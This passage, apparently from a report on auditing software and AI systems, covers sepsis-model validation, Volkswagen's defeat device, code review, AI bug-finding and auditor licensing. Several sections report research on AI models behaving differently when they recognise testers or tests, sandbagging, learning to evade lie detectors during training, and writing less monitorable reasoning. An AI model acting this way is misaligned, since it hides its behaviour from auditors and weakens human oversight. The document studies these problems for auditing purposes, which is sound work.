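Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the two teams had defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to decide who had it, although hospitals bill in different ways. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients doctors are already treating, which doesn't help the doctors. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

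Hospitals also differ in their patients. The first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of 922,754 patients and found an overall AUC of 0.65, and chance explained almost none of the variation between sites.

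Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

| Version | Tested by | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First | Epic, three sites | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| First | Michigan team, 2021 | 0.63 |
| First | Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 |
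| Second | Epic, three sites | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Second | Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The second version is clearly better, and this time the outside results support Epic's own. But a hospital still couldn't tell from Epic's figures how to use the model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. Even with thresholds set for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

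Wong and colleagues also excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that met the criteria within an hour of arrival and without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. Counting those cases as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to 42%, although a warning would have given doctors little extra time. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works without that adjustment.

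A hospital can learn most of this by testing the model on its own patients before relying on it. Hospitals can also test the older version, which more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using in August 2025.

### Systems that behave differently under test

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

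More laboratory tests would not have revealed this. Even if thousands of randomly chosen cars had passed, the results would not have shown how the cars performed on the road. The sample-size formula gives a failure rate for real use only if the tests are a random sample of real use.

The regulators' routine checks did not find the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesels, two of them Volkswagens. The road and laboratory results were puzzling, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The researchers' questions led US and Californian regulators to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

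Volkswagen did this on purpose, but AI models can also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking, apparently without anyone intending it. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published a study in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public.

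The model was slightly more cautious about itself with the well-known AI people than with ordinary users. It was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and it marked answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individuals had a much larger effect, and for one AI researcher the model's confidence fell by 5 percentage points. When Zhong and colleagues used that researcher's identity with 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

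Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor may not be able to tell from it that a model has recognised the user. Some older models often mentioned recognising the user. The latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time, though their behaviour still changed.

The study found small average effects, and the models refused borderline requests about as often for well-known AI people as for anyone else. Its main tasks measured what models said about themselves or others more than how well they did real work. The study therefore doesn't show that models hide dangerous behaviour from auditors. A shift of one or two points would hardly matter to an auditor who found that a model failed a fifth of its tests, but it matters more for claims that a failure is very rare. If a model misbehaved in 1% of ordinary conversations but never with someone it identified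 as an AI researcher, that person could run 10,000 tests without seeing the problem. Testing with an invented user doesn't fully solve this, because the model may treat invented people differently from real ones it recognises.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me", during a test of whether it would flatter users' political views. The evaluators called the test "somewhat clumsy". More realistic tests may help, but an auditor can't be sure that a model failed to detect a test just because it didn't mention one.

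Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors cannot trust test environments alone. He wants them to sample what a model does when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, is not convinced by human review of random samples of real use, because this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

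Chiodo's proposal deals with the problem that the Volkswagen tests exposed because it samples real use, but it has the same difficulty with rare failures as any random test. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of a system's 10 million conversations each day. They would wait an average of 100 days to see a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, and by then it would have happened about 10,000 times. If the failure is helping someone make a weapon, even the first time could be too late, so Steinhardt is right that somebody has to look for such failures before release.

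The two approaches work better together. An auditor could take a sample of real conversations, with users' permission, run the same requests in the test environment and compare the results. A large difference would give the auditor reason to distrust the test, as the gap between road and laboratory results did for Volkswagen's cars. Real queries could also improve forecasts. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to a system already in use, to warn the company as a failure becomes more likely. The company would still have to decide in advance which kinds of failure to measure.

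## What reading code and model internals can and cannot reveal

An auditor who can read a system's source code can find errors that no test has triggered. The leap-year mistake that takes thousands of random claims to find may be obvious in one line of the benefits program, and so might the instruction that made Volkswagen's cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. But reviewers overlook many errors in the code they read. The code of a large AI model also reveals little about its behaviour, which depends mostly on billions of numbers learned in training.

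### What a code review covers

A reviewer usually starts from what the program is supposed to do. If a household qualifies under the rules with a monthly income of $1,500 or less, but the code accepts only incomes below $1,500, a reviewer who compares the two will see the mistake and know whom it affects. A tester would find it only by submitting a claim with an income of exactly $1,500.

Reviewers also follow data through the program. They may find a logic fault, such as two parts that each deduct the same allowance. To find security holes, they consider what a hostile user could type. If the program copies a claimant's surname straight into a database command, an attacker can use SQL injection, typing a command in the surname box to read or delete other people's records.

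Other errors lie outside the code, such as the benefits office's merged records or its caseworkers' misuse of a score. A reviewer could have seen from the code that the hospital software predicted cost instead of illness, but not how many sick patients it passed over. The auditor also has to confirm that the code under review is the version in use, since a company could fix an error in one copy and keep running the uncorrected one.

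### How much reviewers miss

Researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, which matters if auditors are to be licensed by years of practice. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

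Reviewers miss some errors partly because they aren't looking for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about code review, and most did not immediately mention security as a focus. In another experiment, 146 participants reviewed code, then looked again after being prompted to consider security. The prompt helped, but many still missed the vulnerability unless the code made it easy to picture an attack. An auditor told only to "review the code" may therefore find less than one given a list of specific failures to look for.

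Routine code review at a large software project also misses vulnerabilities. Researchers studying Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, collected 516 reviews that had caught a security defect and 374 that had missed one. These counts can't be used to calculate the share of defects that reviewers catch, because the researchers assembled the two groups for comparison, and neither includes defects that nobody has found yet.

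### Estimating what everyone missed

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many faults they both missed. If reviewer A finds 12 faults in the benefits program, reviewer B finds 10, and six are on both lists, then B found half of A's faults. That suggests B finds about half of all the faults there are, so B's 10 faults imply a total of 20:

estimated total = A's faults × B's faults ÷ shared faults = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

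Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

The calculation assumes the reviewers' findings are independent, so that B is equally likely to find a fault whether or not A found it. That usually isn't true, even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some faults are easier for everyone to see. For example, a program might have 40 faults, with each reviewer having a 90% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 12 faults, 8.4 of which the other also finds. The formula then estimates a total of 12 × 12 ÷ 8.4, or about 17. The reviewers have found nearly 16 between them, so they would conclude that they are almost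 finished when about 24 faults remain.

The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on payment rules and B on security, their lists will barely overlap even if each has found nearly everything in their own area. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With four shared faults instead of six, the estimate in the first example would be 30.

Two very different lists of faults are a good reason to keep looking, but similar lists are only weak evidence that the program has few faults. The formula also counts every fault equally, regardless of how much harm it causes.

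### Voting machines that had already passed

In 2007, California commissioned University of California researchers to re-examine voting systems it had already certified. Some teams attacked the machines as an intruder might, while others read the source code and documentation. The teams began on 31 May, according to EFF, a digital rights group, and took about two months. The three main systems came from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, according to Government Technology.

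The source code teams found serious problems in all three vendors' voting systems. *California source code study results* (Rubin, 2007) quotes the conclusion that Diebold's software had design flaws that attackers could exploit to affect election outcomes. Many of the possible attacks on Hart's system would have been extremely hard to detect. One reviewer, Matt Blaze, described "significant, deeply-rooted security weaknesses in all three vendors' software" (quoted in Schneier, *More on the California Voting Machine Review*).

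The vendors objected that the review was unrealistic. ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security* reports Hart's complaint that the researchers had "unfettered access" to its code and documents. An ordinary voter with bad intentions would not have that access, which makes an attack less likely but doesn't remove the flaws, and an insider or a thief could obtain the code. Blaze argued that the attack teams had succeeded because the machines' security mechanisms didn't work properly, which the code confirmed. The findings show what an attacker could do but are not evidence that anyone had changed a real result.

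The California Secretary of State withdrew approval of the systems on 3 August 2007, then limited the three vendors' electronic voting machines to one per polling place or to early voting. Ordinary certification had approved these systems, but a second review found their flaws and the state acted on the findings. The second review differed from ordinary certification in several ways, including the reviewers, their access and their instruction to think like attackers, so we can't tell which of these led to the different result.

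### Two reviews of Toyota's software

Two reviews of Toyota's engine software came to very different conclusions. Toyota had recalled nearly 8 million US vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some people suspected that faulty electronics were also making cars accelerate unexpectedly, so in 2010 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to investigate.

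NASA's engineers examined Toyota's circuits, analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and helped expose vehicles to electromagnetic radiation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. WardsAuto reports that they had unrestricted access to Toyota's data and designs. NHTSA combined NASA's work with its own study of complaints, warranty data and crash investigations, according to the National Academies. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood then announced, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

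Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that runs inside machines, later examined the code as an expert witness in a lawsuit against Toyota over the crash of a Camry driven by Jean Bookout. The case went to trial in 2013. An engine computer runs several jobs, called tasks, at once. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), Barr testified that one, known in court as Task X, had more likely than not stopped working and caused the crash. In vehicle tests, stopping the task could leave a driver unable to control the throttle. If the driver was already pressing the brake when the task stopped, the acceleration ended only when they fully released the brake.

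Barr also disagreed with Toyota about how much spare memory the software had. A program uses an area of memory called the stack to keep track of unfinished work, and if the stack overflows, the program can overwrite other data. Dunn reports in *Toyota's killer firmware* that Toyota had claimed its software used 41% of the stack, but Barr calculated about 94%. A reviewer who accepted Toyota's figure would have had little reason to investigate an overflow.

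Some of the criticism concerned how Toyota had developed the software. Philip Koopman, another expert witness, objected to its more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of the program can change. Barr and Koopman also said that Toyota had not peer-reviewed its code and had not checked the source code of a second processor, which came from its supplier Denso and was part of the safety design. Koopman (2014) shows that the throttle system had a main processor and a monitor chip, both of which contained software.

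NASA was looking for an electronic fault that could explain complaints from across the country, while Barr was looking for the cause of one crash on behalf of one side in a civil trial. NASA could therefore be right about most of the complaints even if Barr was right about Bookout's car. But LaHood's statement went further than a code review can justify, because failing to find a fault in a large program does not prove that it has none.

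Barr's conclusion also has a weakness, because it is easier to show that software can fail in a certain way than that it did so on a particular road. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) questions the testimony about Task X, though its author acknowledges that several car manufacturers later hired the author's company. Still, unlike a general assurance that the electronics are safe, Barr's review described a specific fault that other engineers could test.

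### AI models as code reviewers

AI has made it much cheaper to read code closely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched open-source software for bugs with a model it announced in April 2026. The model first ranked each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each focusing on a different file. Each copy looked for possible flaws in the code, ran the program to test them, and reported any bug it found with a demonstration of the attack. Another copy then checked whether the bug was real and important.

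One of the flaws it found had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and marks empty positions with the number 65,535. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them is number 65,535, so the program mistakes an empty position for part of the picture and writes data where it shouldn't. Normal videos have only a few slices per frame. Testers had fed FFmpeg millions of random videos without triggering the flaw, and human reviewers had missed it too. This kind of error is easier to find by reading code than by testing, though Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker could do much with this one.

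A more serious flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It combined two mistakes that were harmless separately, and it let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. Anthropic ran the model about 1,000 times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen other problems. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

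People then have to check the findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects as of May 2026:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

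About 91% of the checked findings were real, but people agreed with the model's high or critical severity ratings in only 62% of cases. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated. The model put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know best whether an attacker can reach the faulty code.

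By September, Anthropic had 26,153 findings, but very few of the flaws had been fixed. Its public ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Its dashboard gave a higher figure of 421 fixes, still less than 2% of the findings. Garrity, whose employer sells data on vulnerabilities, takes the withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figure for real findings. That may be too harsh, because withdrawing a mistaken report can be much quicker than fixing a real flaw. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also found the data puzzling and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers.

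The number of fixes is low partly because AI has found so many flaws. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write repairs fast enough. In the five-link chain, AI has greatly improved recognition, and the bottleneck is now the last link. A company that owns its code and employs its own programmers can act much faster.

The model's share of the improvement is harder to determine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting known flaws but not necessarily in finding them. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 major organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of them with a similar budget.

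The best evidence for this explanation comes from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose developers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in it, and the developers accepted one, which was of low severity. Results from Firefox are evidence against the explanation. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier Claude model. The earlier search probably missed many of the 271, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

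Neither case gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain. Comparing a model's list with one from an experienced person, or from another company's model, would give a better estimate of that number than running the same model twice. Two runs of one model are likely to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the two-reviewer estimate would be too low.

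These results may not carry over to a benefits program. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. They sent Mozilla 112 bugs found by an earlier model, and all were real. The security company Palo Alto Networks searched a range of products with several models, and about 30% of the findings were false alarms at first, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). No tool can automatically confirm that a program has misread a rule about self-employed income. An AI reviewer could compare the code with the law and flag a likely mistake, but somebody would have to decide what the law means.

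### When the behaviour is in the weights

Some learned systems are simple enough to read. A hiring tool might score applicants like this:

score = 3 × years of experience − 2 × years out of work

Anyone can see that the model penalises people who stopped working to raise children, even if it learned both numbers from data.

Source code reveals less about the behaviour of a large language model than about that of conventional software. The code describes how to combine the model's weights with a user's input, but two models with identical code can behave very differently if their developers trained them on different data. Reading the weights is not practical either. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small models in Angell and colleagues' tests, has about 8 billion of them, which would take more than 250 years to read at one per second, and a single weight means almost nothing on its own. An engineer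 could find and read the instructions that Volkswagen's software used to detect a test, but a language model that behaved differently under test might have no such instructions, because the behaviour could be spread across many of its weights.

Code review is still useful for the ordinary software around a model. If a chatbot gives one customer another customer's address, the cause may be a faulty database request, which a reviewer can find without understanding the model.

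An auditor with access to a model's weights can calculate which small changes to a question would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing at different wordings. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. With access to training data and internal documents, the auditor can look for possible sources of unwanted behavior and find out which problems the developer already knew about. An outsider who can only send questions must infer everything from the answers.

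Another method is to look at activations, the temporary values a model calculates while it processes text. Say an auditor wants to detect lying. The auditor collects examples of the model answering honestly and dishonestly, records the activations, and trains a small program called a probe to tell the two apart:

probe score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Each *a* is one activation, each *w* is how strongly that activation indicates lying, and *b* sets the threshold. A score above zero means the activations look more like those in the dishonest examples.

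Like a second model that judges test answers, a probe raises mostly false alarms when the failure is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is a lie, a probe that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers will flag about 100 honest answers for every lie it catches. An auditor could still save a lot of reading by checking only the flagged answers, which are about 1% of the total.

The examples of lying matter even more, because researchers usually get them by telling a model to lie or by training it to. If a model's activations look different when it deceives people for some other reason, the probe may miss the behaviour the auditor is worried about. The auditor could not tell this from the probe's 95% success rate on the examples.

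### Tests of methods for finding hidden behaviour

Researchers can use an auditing game to measure how well such methods work. One team gives some models a hidden flaw, and another team tries to identify which models have it. Because the first team knows the answers, researchers can calculate the true detection rate, which is almost never possible in audits of real systems.

Researchers have used this design to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The investigators had to distinguish sandbagging models from models that were bad at the task, and neither output testing nor simple methods of reading the models' internals could do this consistently. An auditor with full access could therefore still pass a model that was hiding a dangerous ability. However, the researchers created the flaws in this game on purpose, and flaws that arise in ordinary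 training could be easier or harder to find.

Developers can also make a detector less useful by training against it. In experiments that penalised models whenever a lie detector flagged them, some models became more honest and others learned to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a high share of lies and when the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. If a developer has used a detector in training, an auditor who gets a clean result from the same detector can't tell whether the model became more honest or learned to evade it. An auditor would do better to use a detector the developer has never seen.

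The companies with the most access to their own models have scaled back their efforts to understand them completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It has found a full account of a model's mechanisms difficult to achieve, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

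Anthropic's researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and the company already runs monitors based on tools that do this. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also uses internal evidence to investigate why a model acted as it did in incidents such as cyberattacks by AI models on real systems. This is easier than a general audit because the investigators already know that something went wrong and roughly where to look.

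Auditors increasingly need these tools because they can learn less from models' written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hope eventually to calculate the chance of a rare failure from a model's internals without ever seeing the failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes their plan, which is to watch the structures that form inside a model during training, use them to predict its behaviour over a whole range of inputs, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. This would avoid the huge number of random tests that an auditor otherwise needs to find a rare failure. Several of the methods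 the plan needs don't exist yet.

For now, internal evidence is most useful when an auditor can check it against behaviour, much as Mythos Preview ran a program to check what it had inferred from the code. For example, if activations suggest that a model has recognised a test, the auditor could suppress those activations and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its first result was too favourable. If its behaviour doesn't change, the auditor learns less, because the suppressed activations may not have been the ones that affected it.

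## Whether certifying auditors improves their work

An auditor can have the right records and code and still fail to recognise the error in them. Governments and employers often try to prevent this by asking for a credential, and people who want credentials for AI auditors often point to the accountant's licence. Researchers have found much better evidence for some parts of that licence than for others.

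### What goes into an accountant's licence

In the US, only a certified public accountant (CPA) can legally audit a listed company's accounts. To get the licence, a candidate must complete a set amount of university education, pass a national exam and do some supervised work. Licensed accountants must then keep up their training, and a state board can discipline them or withdraw the licence. Investors can also sue an auditor for careless work.

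These requirements could improve audits in different ways. Training can teach people to find errors they would otherwise have missed. An exam can keep out people who would miss them, even if nobody learns anything by preparing for it. The threat of discipline or a lawsuit can make a competent auditor work harder. But a requirement that takes time or money to meet may just reduce the number of auditors, which lets those with a licence charge more. The economist Milton Friedman thought this was the main effect of licensing.

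Suppose 200 people want to become auditors. Half would find 70% of the errors and the other half would find 30%, for an average of 50%. An exam that passes 90% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker one lets in 90 strong candidates and 30 weak ones, and the average rises to 60%. If the government then adds a requirement that deters 15% of each group, the average stays at 60%, but there are only 102 auditors instead of 120.

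### A fifth year at university

US states used to require 120 semester hours of university courses for an accounting license, which usually took four years. Florida raised this to 150 hours in 1983, and every other state had followed by 2015. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, said the change would help ensure the quality of future audits. Because the states acted at different times, *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) could compare universities in states that had the new rule with those in states that did not have it yet.

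The rule reduced the number of people taking the exam for the first time by about 15%. Candidates rushed to take it in the year before their state's rule began, when numbers rose by 21%. The rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. The number who passed all four sections in one sitting fell by 10% and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An extra year of study may cost able people more, since they could be earning a good salary elsewhere.

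Losing candidates who fail every section raises the pass rate without improving the profession, because those candidates would not have received a licence anyway. A regulator who looked only at the pass rate might have thought the rule was attracting better people. In the raw figures, the share of candidates who passed every section rose from 16% to 17% under the rule, while the average number who did so at each university fell from 3.75 to 2.87 per sitting.

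Barrios studied how the new CPAs did at work, using the LinkedIn career histories of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states. CPAs who had qualified under the rule were promoted no sooner than others of the same sex who started work in the same year. They were promoted sooner in a comparison that ignored sex and starting year, but they had also graduated 14 years later on average, and promotion had become faster over time. They did not become partners any sooner or stay with their employers any longer. Supporters of the rule had also hoped it would improve CPAs' writing, but these CPAs' job descriptions on LinkedIn were slightly shorter than other people's and equally complex.

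They also left public accounting at about the same rate as other CPAs. An earlier version of *Occupational licensing and accountant quality* had found that they left faster, so the result may depend on how the comparison is made. The data are also consistent with anything from 71 fewer days in public accounting to 217 more, so a modest benefit is possible. But the career histories did show that CPAs with master's degrees were promoted faster than those without, so poor data probably don't explain why the rule seemed to make no difference.

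One likely explanation is that candidates could fill the extra 30 hours with almost any courses. Oklahoma's original bill would have required graduate courses, but it passed only after four-year universities had lobbied to remove that condition. The study is good evidence against requiring more education without specifying its content, but much weaker evidence against requiring a course that teaches auditors to spot forged invoices.

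### Promotions and missed errors

None of these outcomes measures how many errors an auditor found. Barrios chose career measures because audit results also depend on the client, the firm and the risk of lawsuits, which makes one person's contribution hard to see. At the state level, promotion speed and time with an employer tended to go with better audit results. *Can individual auditors' career advancements predict audit partner quality?* supports this choice with data on more than 2,000 audit partners. Partners who had moved to a more prestigious firm performed better audits, judging by their clients' accruals and by the warnings the partners gave that a client might not survive.

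Firms also promote people for other reasons. Fredriksson, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *Is professional exam performance associated with career success for Big 4 auditors?*, cite research from Germany showing that auditors who win prestigious new clients and build networks are more likely to become partners. An auditor who lets an important client keep a doubtful figure might therefore have a better career than one who insists on correcting it.

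Fredriksson and colleagues followed 476 auditors at the four largest firms in Finland from 2003 to 2016. Men with higher exam scores later earned more, were more likely to become partners and had larger client portfolios. For women, these links were weak or absent, although they had scored about as well as the men. If the exam measured auditing skill and firms promoted people only for that skill, the results for men and women should have been similar. Career success is therefore a doubtful measure of how well someone audits, at least for women. The study included only auditors who had passed the exam, so it can't show whether those who failed would have been worse auditors.

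### Degrees, traineeships and the quality of accounts

Other researchers have compared auditors' qualifications with their clients' published accounts. They often look for abnormal accruals, which are accounting estimates larger than a company's business seems to explain. These can be a sign that managers have adjusted the results. *Entrance requirements to the audit profession within the EU and audit quality* covers 3,782 companies in 20 EU countries. Accruals showed fewer signs of adjustment in countries that required auditors to have a master's degree instead of a bachelor's, and in those that required a traineeship of at least three years. The evidence on requiring a professional oath was mixed.

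This is weak support for supervised experience. Companies in the same country share the same entry rules, so the study compares only 20 sets of rules, and countries with long traineeships may also have stricter courts or tax inspectors. In the US, audits tend to be better when the partner in charge has a graduate degree, but firms might give those partners the clients with the best records. *Archival research on audit partners*, a review by Hardies, Hossain and Chapple, found mixed evidence on whether partners' personal characteristics affect their audits. In the code review experiment, experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

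The drawbacks of requiring extra education are clearer. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (Sutherland, 2023) found that the 150-hour rule reduced entry by 13% more among minority candidates than among others, and linked the difference to family income and financial aid. A profession that loses these candidates may also lose people who would notice errors that affect their own communities.

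At least half of states are now creating routes to a licence that require less education and let candidates substitute work experience, according to Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants*. This seems sensible, since the extra year of education had a measurable downside and no clear benefit. The change also gives researchers another chance to compare states that change their rules at different times. They would learn more if audit firms let them see how many misstatements each new auditor found.

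### Cheating by licensed auditors

In June 2022, EY agreed to pay $100 million to settle an SEC case over cheating by its US staff. Guo reports in *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement against audit firms’ exam cheating scandals* that 49 of the firm's auditors had used answer keys in the ethics part of the CPA exam. More than 200 had exploited a flaw in the firm's test software to pass training courses without enough correct answers, and hundreds had shared answers. The SEC also penalised EY for misleading its investigation.

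More than 1,200 people at PwC Canada and 1,131 at KPMG Australia were also involved in sharing answers to training tests. In April 2024, the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest fine at the time, after hundreds of staff, including senior leaders, had shared answers. In June 2025, the PCAOB fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million over similar cheating.

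Nearly all of this cheating was on internal training or ethics tests, so it doesn't show that these auditors lacked the technical knowledge to pass the main CPA exam. But a record of completed training may mean only that someone had the answers. The cheating also raises doubts about honesty, which matters when an auditor has to tell a client something unwelcome. Some EY staff who had not cheated knew that colleagues had and did not report it.

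Guo then used eight cases and data on US-listed companies from 2004 to 2023 to study what happened after regulators punished audit firms for cheating. The punished firms became more likely to report that a client's internal controls were inadequate. They gave these opinions to clients that later had to restate their accounts, which suggests the opinions were justified. The firms also charged more, apparently because they did more work.

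These firms probably did not replace most of their licensed staff, so the improvement suggests that their auditors could have found or reported more weaknesses all along. This fits the earlier evidence that most companies with weak controls and wrong accounts had not disclosed the weakness. There were only eight cases, and Guo could study only whole firms because regulators rarely name the offices where people cheated. Even so, this is more direct evidence for discipline than anyone has found for the extra year of study, because it concerns what auditors reported rather than how their careers went.

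### Credentials for AI auditors

Several organisations now offer credentials to people who examine AI. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, launched Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) in 2025 for people who already hold an audit credential, such as its own certificate for information systems auditors or a CPA licence. The multiple-choice exam covers the governance and risks of AI, how organisations run AI systems, and audit tools and techniques. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential. Anyone can take its multiple-choice exam, which covers laws, standards and managing AI more than auditing. ForHumanity, a nonprofit, writes audit criteria based on particular laws, then trains and certifies people to apply those criteria.

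A multiple-choice exam is better at testing whether a candidate can define an impact ratio than whether they would notice a mistake in a real audit. Many of New York's published bias audits contained impossible ratios, even though the auditors could look up the formula.

Buyers have little to help them choose between credentials. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) says the quality of existing certifications in AI assurance, the British term for checking AI systems and vouching for them, is difficult to judge. At the time, none of those certifications came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. An auditor could pass an exam on one of those tools and then reach wrong conclusions by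 using it.

Researchers can test a credential by planting errors in a system and comparing how often people with and without the credential find them. Suppose they plant one serious error in a copy of a benefits program and give each person a day to look for it. If 50% of people without the credential find the error and 65% of people with it do, a study with about 170 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing AI incidents at certified and uncertified companies would be far harder, because it could require data from thousands of companies.

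A simple comparison would not show that the course had taught anyone anything, though. Good auditors may be more likely to seek a credential, and those who passed might have found the error 62% of the time before they started studying. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to take the course, then test everyone afterwards. Someone hiring an auditor might not care about the distinction, since a credential that only identifies good auditors is still useful, but a government that wants more good auditors should care whether the course produces them.

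*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, surveyed 152 people involved in algorithm auditing and recommended formally evaluating auditors and potentially accrediting them. Evaluation should come first, because a credential is hard to trust until someone has measured whether the people who hold it do better work.

### Is there enough settled knowledge to examine?

Software engineers had a similar dispute around the time Texas began licensing them in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computing professionals, opposed licensing because it thought a licence was premature and would not make software more reliable. If experts do not agree on which methods produce safe software, an exam can only test whether candidates know methods that may not work, and the public may trust the licence anyway.

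A national licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013, but the council of state licensing boards that ran it stopped offering it after April 2019, when only 81 people had taken it. The low turnout doesn't prove that the ACM was right about the exam's content, because most software engineers could work without a licence and had little reason to take the exam.

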